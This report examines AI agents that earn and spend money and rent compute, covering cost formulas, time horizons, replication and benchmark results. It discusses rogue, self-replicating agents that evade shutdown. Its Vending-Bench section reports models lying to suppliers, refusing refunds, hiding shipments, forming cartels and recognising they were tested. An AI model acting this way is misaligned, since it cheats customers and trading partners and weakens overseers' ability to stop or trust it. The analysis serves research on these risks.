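# AI agents that acquire money and compute: effects on AI progress, market limits and safety

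## What it means for an AI agent to hold money and compute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code environment or a payment account. During 2026, banks, card issuers and cloud companies began offering accounts built for agents. Some developers are trying to build agents that earn enough to pay for their own computing power, or "compute". Whether anyone can stop such an agent depends on its payment, hosting and legal arrangements, which vary considerably.

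*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a typical case. Bottleneck Labs built an agent named Saul on an OpenAI model and gave it a checking account with $250, a virtual Visa card with $100, an email address, a Mac mini and a small iPhone app to sell. Saul had 24 hours to grow the business, but it had trouble spending the money. When it tried to pay a user-testing service $99.50, the bank's software failed to return the security code for a new card, and the login session for the Visa card had expired. A bank transfer also failed, because Saul had keys to the bank's programming interface but no login for the account. Saul eventually emailed the testing service for transfer instructions. The combined balance ended the day $99.50 lower, with no new revenue.

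Saul worked on a machine that its owners had set up, but an agent can also get its own hosting. Since April 2026 agents have been able to open accounts with Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and software, on behalf of a user who has signed in to the payments company Stripe. The agent can then buy a domain name and put an application online. According to Cloudflare (2026), a human must accept the terms of service. By default, Stripe caps the agent's spending at $100 a month per provider. In both cases the agent has a sponsor, a person or organisation that pays its bills and can cut it off.

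### What running an agent costs

Running a finished model is called inference, as against training, which produces or improves one. Providers charge for inference by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends the whole history of the session again at every step. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, break the price of one call into four parts:

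C = (r × R) + (w × W) + (u × U) + (o × O)

R is the number of tokens that the provider has already stored from earlier calls, W is the number of new tokens it stores for later, U is the number of new tokens it does not store, and O is the number of tokens the model writes. The lowercase letters are the prices per token. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the researchers paid $0.22 per million stored tokens and $22 per million written tokens. Stored tokens are cheap, but the agent pays for all of them again at each step. With 100,000 tokens of history, a simple file search costs 2.2 cents before counting the tokens the model writes, and a thousand such searches cost $22. In long real-world sessions, this re-reading made up as much as 73% of the total bill. Saul used 320.7 million prompt tokens over 1,129 tool calls, or about 284,000 per call.

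Agents also have to pay for tools and hosting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and software environments took up at least as much of the running time as the model. A single session could need 28 gigabytes of working memory. Sessions in commercial use also sat idle for minutes or hours while occupying memory and disk space, so an agent waiting for an email can still cost money. Purchases may be the smallest expense. In a later trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents used about $2,800 of inference over 72 hours and spent $360 on everything else.

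Copying an agent, by contrast, costs next to nothing. It only requires transferring the agent's code, saved memory, passwords and, if the developer has published them, the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. But the copy needs a chip to run on. Even for a small model with eight billion weights, the set-up in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) uses an A100 chip rented at $2.50 an hour, or about $1,800 a month. One chip can serve dozens of conversations at once, which makes each token very cheap, but a single copy doing one job has to pay for the whole hour. An agent built on a closed model cannot copy the weights, so each copy has to buy inference from whoever sells that model.

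Rental firms price compute by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip. Analysts add up chips of different strengths by converting them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

### Four kinds of control

An agent can "have money" in very different senses. Most agents with payment tools have permission to spend part of a sponsor's budget, but the sponsor still owns the money. Consumers as well as companies can now give agents this permission. In November 2026, ChatGPT gained a Wallet feature that lets its agents buy things on a user's behalf, as Bonk reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

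Holding the key to a cryptocurrency wallet gives an agent more direct control. The key is a long secret number that lets whoever has it sign transfers. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who or what produced it. An agent that can read the key can therefore move the funds without anyone's approval. So can anyone else with a copy, including a developer who set up the wallet and kept the key.

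AI agents have no legal identity and cannot own assets or enter binding agreements (Xu, 2026, *The Agent Economy*). An agent placed inside a shell company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. An agent with the only key to a wallet therefore controls the funds but does not legally own them.

Control of compute is separate from holding money. Saul had administrator rights over a computer it had not paid for. An agent with plenty of money still stops running when its host switches off the server, unless it has already arranged to run somewhere else.

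A self-funding agent is one whose earnings cover its running costs over a stated period, whoever legally owns the earnings. A rogue agent is one that no person or organisation controls. It might be self-funding, or it might instead rely on stolen passwords or on money somebody left in a wallet.

### How an agent can pay, and who can block the payment

Cards are the most familiar route. Mercury, an American business-banking company, launched virtual cards for agents in August 2026. A human creates the card and sets its limit; the agent retrieves the number and security code and pays without further approval. The agent cannot raise the limit or unfreeze the card, and the customer is responsible for what the agent buys, much as for an employee's purchases, according to Mercury's *Agent cards*. Charges outside the customer's rules fail automatically, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Just Got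 Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), and the customer can freeze the card at any time. The card issuer and the merchant can also refuse a charge. Meow, the banking service that Saul used, also lets agents issue cards, but these stay within the customer's account and spending controls, according to Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026).

A bank account held through a sponsor works similarly. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the payments group Ant International introduced a business account in September 2026 that lets agents move money under set permissions. The business can withdraw those permissions, and the bank can halt a transfer or freeze the account, either by its own choice or because a government requires it.

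An AI agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank. In general, nobody can freeze a balance or reverse a transfer on a network such as Bitcoin, and Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that this makes harm by agents harder to stop. Exchanges that convert coins into ordinary money still have some control, as do firms that keep keys for their customers. Stablecoins, which their issuers aim to hold at a fixed value such as one dollar, are also easier to block. Circle, the issuer of USDC, can stop an address from sending or receiving its coins, though its policy reserves this for legal orders and threats to the security of the coin's network. Marino and Juels note that users can get around many of these controls by choosing lax exchanges or services that disguise the origin of funds.

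The x402 protocol lets one program charge another. A server answers a request with a price, and the agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the signature attached, as Coinbase's *FAQ* explains. Coinbase developed x402, and a foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, has run it since July 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Circle notes that the protocol itself moves no money. A go-between called a facilitator usually does this, and it can refuse to process a payment. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, but anyone can set up another one. The payments have been small so far. Coinbase reports more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million in total, an average of under 30 cents each.

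Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that it has permission to make a purchase. According to the AP2 documentation, the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy and its budget, and another signed record ties the final purchase to that mandate. A merchant or payment processor can turn away an agent whose mandate does not match. The payment itself goes by card or through x402, so anyone who can block that payment can also block the purchase. The latest version covers purchases with no human present, according to *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google's announcement that it is giving AP2 to an industry body that writes security standards.

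### Four levels of independence

Payment controls work well on an agent that depends on a sponsor. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen as an agent became less dependent, and set out four levels of independence. An agent at the highest level, called a self-sovereign agent, funds itself, can move or copy itself between hosts, and can adapt, so no single party can easily stop it.

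| Level | What the agent can do | Where people can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, compute and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Controls funds, buys its own services and expects to earn at least what it costs to run | The host shuts down the machine or account, whatever the agent's balance |
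| 3. Replicating | Rents new hosts and transfers its code, keys and memory to them | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones start, or a change in platform rules ends the agent's income |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own code and strategy | No single point; hosts, payment firms and governments would have to act together |

Saul belongs at Level 1, and would have stayed there even if it had made a profit, because its sponsor owned the bank account and the computer. At Level 3, the developer can halt all copies by withdrawing the money if it has them share one wallet, but not if each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets, or an arrangement in which copies pay their developer a sort of tax, to appear earlier because developers profit from them.

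They acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and see earning money reliably as a main obstacle. The ladder also omits some cases. An agent that spread over stolen machines would have the persistence of Level 3 without passing through Level 2. And if every copy buys inference from one company's closed model, that company can stop them all, however many hosts they occupy. Qu and colleagues answer such objections by saying that an agent can spread its work over several providers. That seems right where good models are freely downloadable, but the agent must then pay for chips that can run them.

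### Buying compute in quantity

An agent that rents one chip for an afternoon can treat the price as fixed, but an agent that buys thousands can't, because purchases that large can raise the price.

Compute can be rented at short notice at the current price (spot capacity) or contracted for months or years (reserved capacity). A contract for reserved capacity needs a signature that binds somebody, so an agent without a sponsor would have trouble getting such a contract.

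Liquidity is how easily a buyer can get a large quantity quickly without moving the price much. A driver can fill a tank at any petrol station without changing the price. The market is much less liquid for a collector who wants twenty copies of an out-of-print book by Friday. The collector's own purchases will also push up the price, an effect called price impact. The first copy costs $15, but the tenth may cost $60 once the cheaper ones have gone.

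A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however much the other inputs increase. A bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a fifth baker, because bakers are a poor substitute for an oven. How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. Economists disagree about how well research labour and compute can replace each other in AI research.

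### Three questions and the evidence on them

Whether AI agents spend a sponsor's budget or funds that no person controls may affect whether they could remove bottlenecks on AI development, how far the markets for computing power would limit or slow that, and what dangers the agents pose. A laboratory that lets an agent do its purchasing has no more money than before. But an agent that earns and keeps its own funds is a new buyer, and may be hard to switch off.

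Researchers can use accounting models to calculate how much an agent would have to earn to stay running, but not whether anyone would pay it. Controlled tests measure earning ability under conditions researchers choose. Trials with real money add actual customers and spam filters, but they have been few and short. Records of deployed agents cover far more activity, but often don't show how much of the work a human did.

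Price data are good evidence of what compute costs in the amounts people already buy, but much weaker evidence of how a sudden large order would affect the market. Growth models connect extra compute or research labour to the pace of AI progress, and their results depend heavily on the elasticity the modeller assumes. Estimates of the threat from rogue agents must combine measured abilities with judgement about events that have not happened. Legal proposals identify who could be held responsible for an agent's spending, but most have not been tested in a real case.

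## When an agent can pay for its own running costs

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for a self-funding agent as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. C_inf is the cost of inference. C_tool is the cost of outside services, such as a paid search tool. C_cloud is rent for servers and storage. C_tx is the cost of making payments; Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency fees in mind, though an agent paid by card would face similar charges. C_retry is the cost of inference and tool use on failed attempts, which C_inf and C_tool must exclude to avoid double counting.

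Qu and colleagues cite two figures that show the scale of an agent's possible earnings and running costs. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour. Running an agent continuously at that price would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the blog's earnings for everything else. The condition also omits some costs that a real business would have, including advertising, refunds and freelance platforms' commissions.

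An agent can meet the condition and still go bankrupt. Suppose each job costs $30 to attempt and has a 40% chance of paying $100. The agent makes $10 a job on average. But if it starts with $90, it has a 22% chance of failing its first three jobs and running out of money.

But Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could cover its running costs with one narrow line of work, even if that work paid only now and then. An agent that shuts down completely between jobs pays for little more than storage while it is off.

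### How failure raises the cost of long jobs

C_retry can outgrow all the other costs as jobs get longer. The best data on this come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon, or T50, is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

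A very simple rule fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed. The rule is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t/T50)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. An agent with a five-hour horizon completes a ten-hour task a quarter of the time and a twenty-hour task one time in sixteen. Ord suggests this is because long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the task. Customers who want reliable work can therefore use an agent only for much shorter tasks. It can reach 90% success only on tasks about a seventh as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

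Now suppose that every failed attempt runs to the end, that somebody notices the failure, and that the agent then starts again. It will need 2^(t/T50) attempts on average. If an attempt costs c for each hour of human work in the task, the expected cost of one success is

c × t × 2^(t/T50)

A human who charges w an hour costs w × t, which grows much more slowly. At some length the agent becomes the more expensive of the two, however cheap its inference. This is the "cost wall", and it stands at

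t = T50 × log₂(w/c)

Suppose an agent with a five-hour horizon costs $15 for each hour of human work, and a human charges $120. (The prices are only illustrative.) A single attempt by the agent costs an eighth as much as the human, and log₂ 8 is 3, so the agent stops being cheaper once a job is longer than three horizons, or 15 hours. Halving the agent's costs would raise this limit to 20 hours, and doubling its horizon would raise it to 30. Better reliability therefore does much more than cheaper inference to make long jobs profitable.

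Later work has softened the wall. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure fall as a task goes on:

P = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's rule. When k is below 1, the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a k of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and that Ord has since concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". With the same illustrative prices and a k of 0.7, the wall moves from 15 hours to 24.

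| Length of task | Cost of a human | Agent's cost per success, constant hazard | Agent's cost per success, Weibull (k = 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | $600 | $150 | $150 |
| 10 hours | $1,200 | $600 | $460 |
| 20 hours | $2,400 | $4,800 | $1,870 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $153,600 | $11,700 |

These figures assume that detecting failures is free. If a person paid $120 an hour has to check every attempt, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, each attempt costs another $12 per hour of work. Under a constant hazard, this lowers the break-even task length from 15 hours to about 11. Even if compute were free, the cost of checking would limit it to about 17 hours. Agents should therefore do best at work that software can check, such as code that comes with tests.

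### Retrying, walking away and splitting the job

The formulas also assume that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which is often false. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the mixed tasks are coin flips. The agent's first attempt then succeeds half the time, but when it retries the tasks it failed, it succeeds only one time in six, because it can never do most of them. Zhao reports a similar pattern across METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

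Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same Weibull curve as a hazard that falls during each task. So the curve alone cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If the gentle slope comes from easy tasks in the mixture, retrying a hard task may cost far more than the last column of the table implies.

A self-funding agent can avoid much of this problem by not retrying failed jobs. If it attempts each job once and gets the human rate only when it succeeds, it breaks even when P × w × t equals c × t. That gives the same maximum length as before, and the calculation doesn't depend on what would happen on a second attempt. An agent that could tell in advance which jobs it always completes would do better. But customers who receive bad work leave bad reviews, and an agent with a 50% failure rate may soon have trouble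 finding work.

An agent can also avoid the steep rise in cost on long jobs by splitting them up. Under the constant-hazard rule, the forty-hour task in the table needs 256 attempts. If the agent can divide it into eight five-hour parts and test each part before starting the next, it needs only two attempts per part, and the total cost falls from $153,600 to $1,200.

An experiment by Zhao suggests that shorter pieces might also reduce errors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, carried out chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. In a follow-up, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from freelance work, though, and many jobs don't divide neatly. METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split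 into independent parts, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. The cost wall describes that kind of work much better than it describes a job made up of small, separate tasks.

### What longer time horizons do to the wall

The five-hour horizon in these examples was about right for the best measured model at the start of 2026. It was soon out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. With the same prices as before, a 12-hour horizon puts the wall at 36 hours under a constant hazard and 58 hours under the Weibull curve. The forty-hour task would need ten attempts instead of 256. (This assumes that the newer model costs no more per attempt, which may not be true if it thinks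 for longer.)

Forecasts of when long jobs will become profitable depend heavily on how quickly the horizon grows. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months. An agent's horizon would grow from five hours to forty in 21 months at the older rate and in about 11 at the newer one.

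The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide partly because there are few long tasks to test on. In its January update, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size has a very large effect on costs, because the horizon appears in an exponent in the cost calculation. An agent with a measured horizon of 12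 hours might need three attempts at the forty-hour task, or about 200.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes a human barely predicts how hard it is for an AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but predicts it much better outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A formula that depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon does not capture this difference.

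In November 2026, METR published an expanded set of tests that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models continued to improve quickly but were weaker on tasks where success is hard to check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

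Paid work may be harder for agents than any of these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from general benchmark scores, with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap also applied to a freelancing agent's 50% horizon, that horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 22 minutes, and the wall would be at roughly an hour. This is only a rough guide, because research inside an AI company differs from freelance work. But it suggests that measured earnings are better evidence than time horizons of whether an agent can support itself.

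### How fast an agent could grow by reinvesting

Suppose that an agent does clear its costs and spends the surplus on more compute. The following example is illustrative; its prices and earnings are assumptions. One unit consists of eight H100 chips at $2.88 an hour each, or $553 a day. It earns $700 a day, and the landlord wants 30 days' rent in advance. The agent therefore saves $147 a day towards the $16,589 it needs to open another unit. Its daily growth rate is

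growth = (earnings − rent) ÷ (30 × rent)

which comes to 0.89%. At that rate the number of units doubles about every 78 days, and one unit becomes 25 after a year.

| Case | Daily surplus per unit | Daily growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumptions | $147 | 0.89% | 78 days |
| Earnings fall 10% | $77 | 0.46% | 150 days |
| Rent rises 20% | $36 | 0.18% | 379 days |
| Rent rises above about $3.65 per chip-hour | Loss | None | None |
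| Landlord wants one day's rent in advance | $147 | 27% | 3 days |

The growth rate is very sensitive to the margin between earnings and rent. A 20% rise in rent removes three quarters of the surplus and also increases the deposit, so doubling takes almost five times as long. The payment terms matter just as much. If the agent had to pay only one day's rent in advance, it could double in three days, although it would surely run out of customers almost at once.

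Shutdowns also slow growth. With growth of 0.89% a day, new copies outpace shutdowns only if a unit survives at least 113 days on average, assuming hosts keep the prepaid rent when they shut a unit down. With the higher rent, it must survive about 18 months.

### Would the copies earn as much as the original?

The argument for exponential growth assumes, as the example does, that earnings per unit stay constant. An agent that earns more than it spends can keep running, and if it saves enough, it can pay for a copy, which can do the same. In fuller versions of the argument, the copies also differ. Each one passes on what it has learned about finding clients or avoiding wasted tokens, and the most profitable variants multiply. On this view, a single profitable agent could start a large and improving population.

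Each step is plausible for the first few copies, but a copy competes with the original for the same customers. If one agent charges $700 for a day's work that costs $553 to produce, an identical agent can charge $650 and still make money, and a third can charge $600. Bidding continues until the price is close to $553. The agents then earn a subsistence income, which is enough to keep running but leaves nothing to spend on copies.

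In this case earnings need to fall by only 21% for growth to stop. If customers buy 1% more work for every 1% fall in price, agents will reach that point after adding about 27% to the total work on offer. A small population of agents in a large market could double several times before then. It could also grow further by displacing people. Human freelancers can't live on earnings that only cover an agent's running costs, so many would leave as prices fell, and agents could take over their customers. Qu and colleagues expect this sort of pressure on wages, particularly in junior and mid-level programming.

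Self-funding agents would also compete with agents that have sponsors. A customer who can buy the same model directly has little reason to pay an independent agent a large markup. A company with a long-term contract for cheap compute could undercut an agent that rents by the hour. This competition seems to me a bigger obstacle than rivalry among the copies, because sponsored agents are already numerous and an independent agent would face them from the start.

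Competition limits agents' growth more than their survival. An agent on a subsistence income still breaks even, so a market could hold many agents that keep running without getting richer. They would have no profit margin, though, so any rise in rent would put them all at a loss, and those with the smallest reserves would shut down first. Most of the profit would go to the owners of whatever was scarce, such as chips or the best models.

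An agent can earn more than its running costs if it has something its rivals can't copy. Code and prompts are poor protection, since copying them costs almost nothing. A long record of good reviews, private data or an unreleased model would be better. Some protections that people use are harder for an agent to get, because it can't hold a professional licence or sign an exclusive contract in its own name. Learning from experience might give it an advantage, but Qu and colleagues note that agents that modify themselves often get worse at things they could already do.

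An agent can also profit from being first in a new line of work, because it might keep its full margin for months. Under the assumptions above, a year without competitors would turn one unit into 25. The agent could keep those units, its savings and its reputation after prices fell.

Crime also weakens the competition argument. Law-abiding companies don't enter the market for fraud or extortion, so they don't push down its returns, and an agent running on stolen compute pays almost nothing for it. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may drift towards illegal work for this reason, even if its developer intended something harmless. But criminals can also run sponsored agents, and victims improve their defences, so high returns from crime may not last either. How long they would last is one of the main uncertainties in estimates of how far rogue agents could spread.

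## Controlled tests of whether agents can earn money

The break-even condition depends on an agent's revenue, which has to be measured rather than calculated. Researchers have tried to measure it by having agents run businesses in simulated markets, and by having people grade agents' work on tasks that someone once paid for. No customer pays in these tests, so the dollar figures are scores rather than actual revenue.

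### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that builds simulated and real businesses for AI agents to run, has produced the longest record of such tests. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. The agent searched the web for products, ordered them from wholesalers by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about what they sell. A second agent did the physical jobs, such as restocking the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

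The simulation used a formula to calculate how much customers bought. A language model gave each product a reference price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a price 10% above the reference would cut sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusted sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and added random noise.

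One person with no knowledge of the test played it for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $907. The other seven models finished below the human, four of them with less than the $500 they started with. A single person is a weak baseline. The models were also much less reliable than their averages suggest. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476.

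Many of the bad runs began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a wholesaler's email, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later, but one Sonnet agent declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats over goods that had arrived, shortening the deadline in them from 30 days to one second.

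Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (its context window), plus any notes it had saved. But Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after the window filled, and across the models there was little correlation (0.17) between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with longer windows did worse.

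The researchers also varied GPT-4o mini's finances. With $100 instead of $500, it sold far fewer items because it had less time to find a supplier before the fees used up its cash. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Fairly small changes in costs and reserves were therefore enough to cause the bankruptcy problem from the break-even calculation. Removing the fee did not raise sales; the agent often just waited for the next day.

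### Scores in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the simulation to a year and makes it harder. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

Models have improved quickly at this, and a straight line through the record scores rises by $822 a month. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by a Chinese AI news outlet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515. The gap is smaller than Andon Labs' margin of error for Astra, $1,074 either way, so the order could easily be chance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, nearly four times the best agent's score, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by a research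 group that tracks AI progress.

These scores leave out the cost of inference, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives that cost for three models. The last column below shows each score minus that cost and the $500 each agent started with.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Inference cost per run | Profit after inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
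| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

Inference is a very small expense here, but it was by far the largest for Bottleneck Labs' seven agents, mostly because the businesses are different. A vending machine needs few decisions for each dollar it earns, and an agent completes the whole simulated year in 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

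Under the break-even condition, all three agents would comfortably support themselves if they bought inference by the token, but they could not afford to host their own model. At the $2.88 an hour used in the earlier growth example, one H100 chip costs about $25,200 a year, well above even Astra's profit.

Newer models do not always do better on the test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left the machine mostly empty. It did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. Andon Labs hypothesizes that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, which forced it to condense its history more than twice as often and lose details. If so, memory may matter more for these agents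 than it did for those of early 2025.

Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth with $9,628, recognised that it was being tested. According to 新智元, the model recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated supplier bankruptcies as traps and complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Still, a model that treats its trading partners as fake may score below its real ability, and this problem will probably grow as more papers about such tests enter training data.

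### What competition does to earnings

In a multiplayer version called Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own machine at the same location. This offers a small test of the argument that agents will compete away each other's profits. Three models that had played alone also met in four Arena games:

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
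| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition cut their balances but left all three far above the break-even point, a much milder effect than the price war described earlier. But the simulation had only three competitors and no way for others to join, whereas in a real market new competitors could enter when they saw the three making money.

Other groups have built similar tests for different kinds of shop. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a test of vending operations across several sites, lists simulations of a supermarket, a cross-border shop, single online stores and groups of up to four stores that share a warehouse. It also notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded. Some newer tests therefore trace profits and losses to particular actions.

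### Lies, cartels and refused refunds

Some of the simulated profit came from dishonest dealing. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for sodas. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35, and the current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

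Agents have also fixed prices with each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had earlier described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

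It is hard to tell how much money the dishonesty earns. The invented soda price clearly saved Opus 5.5 money. GPT-6 Sol, the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, made 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more than any of the three models that did. An agent can evidently do well in this test without dishonesty, which therefore looks more like a tendency of particular models than a requirement of the business.

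It is also unclear whether these models would treat real people the same way. The instructions tell each agent that it will be judged only on its bank balance, which encourages ruthless behaviour. In its reasoning, Fable 5 once justified skipping a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that reasons like this might behave better with real customers. However, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in the same kind of simulation, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. It would have had no reason to refuse if it had regarded the simulation as a harmless game. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, rather than misconduct that does the most harm. That would be worrying in an agent that controls its own money, because there may be nobody checking its emails.

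### Freelance projects graded by people

Agents are unlikely to support themselves by vending, which is a narrow business. Freelance computer work is a more natural market for them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that professionals had already completed for pay. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). They were supplied by 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

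Each agent receives the client's brief and files and produces a finished piece of work. Human evaluators compare it with the paid professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

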